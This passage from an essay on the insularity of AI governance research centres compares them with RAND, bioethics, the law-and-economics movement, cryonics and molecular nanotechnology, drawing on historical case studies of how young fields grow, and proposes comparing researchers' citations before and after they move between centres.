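They also learned from at least one historian. In *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND*, Schelling (1979) wrote that Brodie had done more than anyone else to teach his generation how to think about surviving among nuclear weapons. Schelling, an economist, helped found the modern study of arms control, one of the fields AI governance researchers are accused of neglecting. A group can evidently be narrow in some ways and still produce work that later groups should read.

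The RAND case also suggests that reference lists can miss intellectual influence. Brodie recalled a British air marshal who insisted that the Royal Air Force owed nothing to the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet, saying he had never heard of Douhet as a young officer. Brodie thought the ideas were too similar in detail to be a coincidence, and observed that people who adopt an idea seldom record where it came from. Some AI governance researchers may likewise have absorbed nuclear strategists' ideas through game theory without citing them.

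### Newcomers whom doctors and lawyers could not ignore

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examines how several other young fields fared. Muehlhauser did the research for Open Philanthropy, which wanted lessons for its work on AI risk. His most thorough case was bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology.

In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised questions that most American doctors regarded as a distraction from treating patients. Philosophers, theologians and people from several other disciplines took them up. The Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations, among others, paid for the first research centres. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million over about a decade did much to transform medical ethics. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the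 subject. In 1984, 84% did, and many of them used a textbook by two bioethicists.

Bioethics shows that an established field's indifference need not isolate newcomers. Doctors had neglected ethics, and bioethicists filled the gap by working with courts, government commissions and hospitals. The historian Robert Baker, whose account Muehlhauser finds the most convincing, contrasts this with Europe, where medical societies kept their authority over ethics and bioethicists remained second-tier advisers. In the Netherlands, the medical association negotiated euthanasia rules with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision.

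Bioethics also counts against blaming philosophy degrees or philanthropic money alone, since it had both. But it had several funders, including a public agency. Muehlhauser also describes the field's influence more than what bioethicists read, and widespread influence does not prove that a field listened to outsiders. Many doctors complained that bioethicists lacked the medical expertise to judge medical decisions.

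The same study covers an unflattering parallel to AI governance. From the 1940s, economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago analysed legal rules as incentives. Douglas Baird, later dean of its law school, recalled that someone like the legal scholar Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then write that everything people said about it was completely wrong, and the specialists would reply that they had been only 80% wrong.

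These newcomers read little, were very sure of themselves and relied heavily on one patron, the Olin Foundation. But law professors could not ignore them, because they wrote for law reviews and worked in law schools. Henry Manne, the movement's main organiser, ran courses in economics for law professors and in law for economists. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his seminars. Muehlhauser takes this history mostly from a book by the political scientist Steven Teles, and warns that he studied the movement less thoroughly than bioethics.

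Manne's courses suggest that concentrated money can pay for contact with outsiders if someone chooses to spend it that way. A comparable programme in AI governance might have taught disaster researchers and machine-learning researchers about each other's fields.

### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Two of the fields in the study, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, remained small and isolated for decades. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposal, chiefly by the engineer Eric Drexler, to use tiny machines to build objects atom by atom.

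Muehlhauser found that advocates of both had appealed to the public before doing much scientific work, and had spoken dismissively of scientists in the most closely related fields. Cryobiologists, who study living tissue at low temperatures, and chemists resented the publicity, and some wrongly believed it was bringing in large sums of money.

The cryobiologists fought back hardest. They called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, changed the bylaws of a professional society to keep them out, and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels. The source for most of this is a cryonicist, as Muehlhauser points out, so a cryobiologist might tell it differently. Chemists and other critics helped push Drexler aside, and in the early 2000s the American government largely left him out of its nanotechnology programme.

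Muehlhauser was very unsure whether any of this had slowed the two fields. Nobody had shown that doctors could revive a frozen person or that Drexler's machines would work, and that alone might explain the slow growth.

AI governance had milder versions of the same features. A bestseller preceded most of the research, and some people on LessWrong had contempt for whole disciplines. But when AI researchers doubted that AI safety involved any real science, FHI's staff responded by attending AI conferences and publishing at them, as Sandberg describes. They got a sceptical field to listen, which the cryonicists never managed. Nothing in Sandberg's history of FHI suggests a similar effort to win over disaster researchers or STS scholars, so the group may have failed to reach them more because it didn't try very hard than because they rejected it.

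### What the comparisons leave

In-house publication is the weakest explanation, since RAND and CSET both relied on it and still reached people well outside their own circles. Small size is only slightly stronger, because GCRI was also small but less insular. The indifference of established fields can't explain why some centres used those fields more than others did, and bioethics grew by taking up questions that established fields had neglected.

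A dominant funder again seems to amplify insularity more than cause it, since the Olin Foundation's money helped bring economists and lawyers together. The social network explanation holds up fairly well, because the Wohlstetter group's close ties distinguished it from colleagues who had the same employer and patron.

The explanation based on researchers' training holds up in a weaker form. Staff with different backgrounds usually drew on different books, but Kaufmann and Bostrom show that a person's degree is a poor guide to what they will read on a given question. RAND's staff feared a coming catastrophe and still published in scholarly journals, although the fear may have made them impatient with history. The idea that researchers chose topics with little obvious literature also holds up, mainly on the evidence of FHI's risk papers.

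None of these verdicts is secure, because there are so few cases. Suppose six conditions had nothing to do with insularity, and a coin toss decided whether each of the five rows in the table of centres had each condition. There would still be about a 17% chance that at least one condition matched the pattern of insularity in all five rows, and about a 71% chance that at least one matched it in at least four.

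The cases also overlap. FHI and CSER had ties, and Drexler was taking part in FHI's seminars by 2012. Muehlhauser chose his fields partly because they resembled AI risk research as he saw it in 2016, and partly because good histories of them existed. Forgotten young fields are missing from the comparison, including any that died out because they ignored everyone else.

Comparing researchers' citations before and after they moved from one centre to another would be a better test. Economists study people who change jobs in the same way, to separate the effect of the workplace from that of the worker. If a researcher who left FHI for CSET soon began to cite more security scholars in papers on similar topics, the centre probably made the difference. If her references stayed the same, she had brought her reading habits with her. Several people did move between these centres, and their papers are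 mostly public, so at least a rough version of this test is possible.
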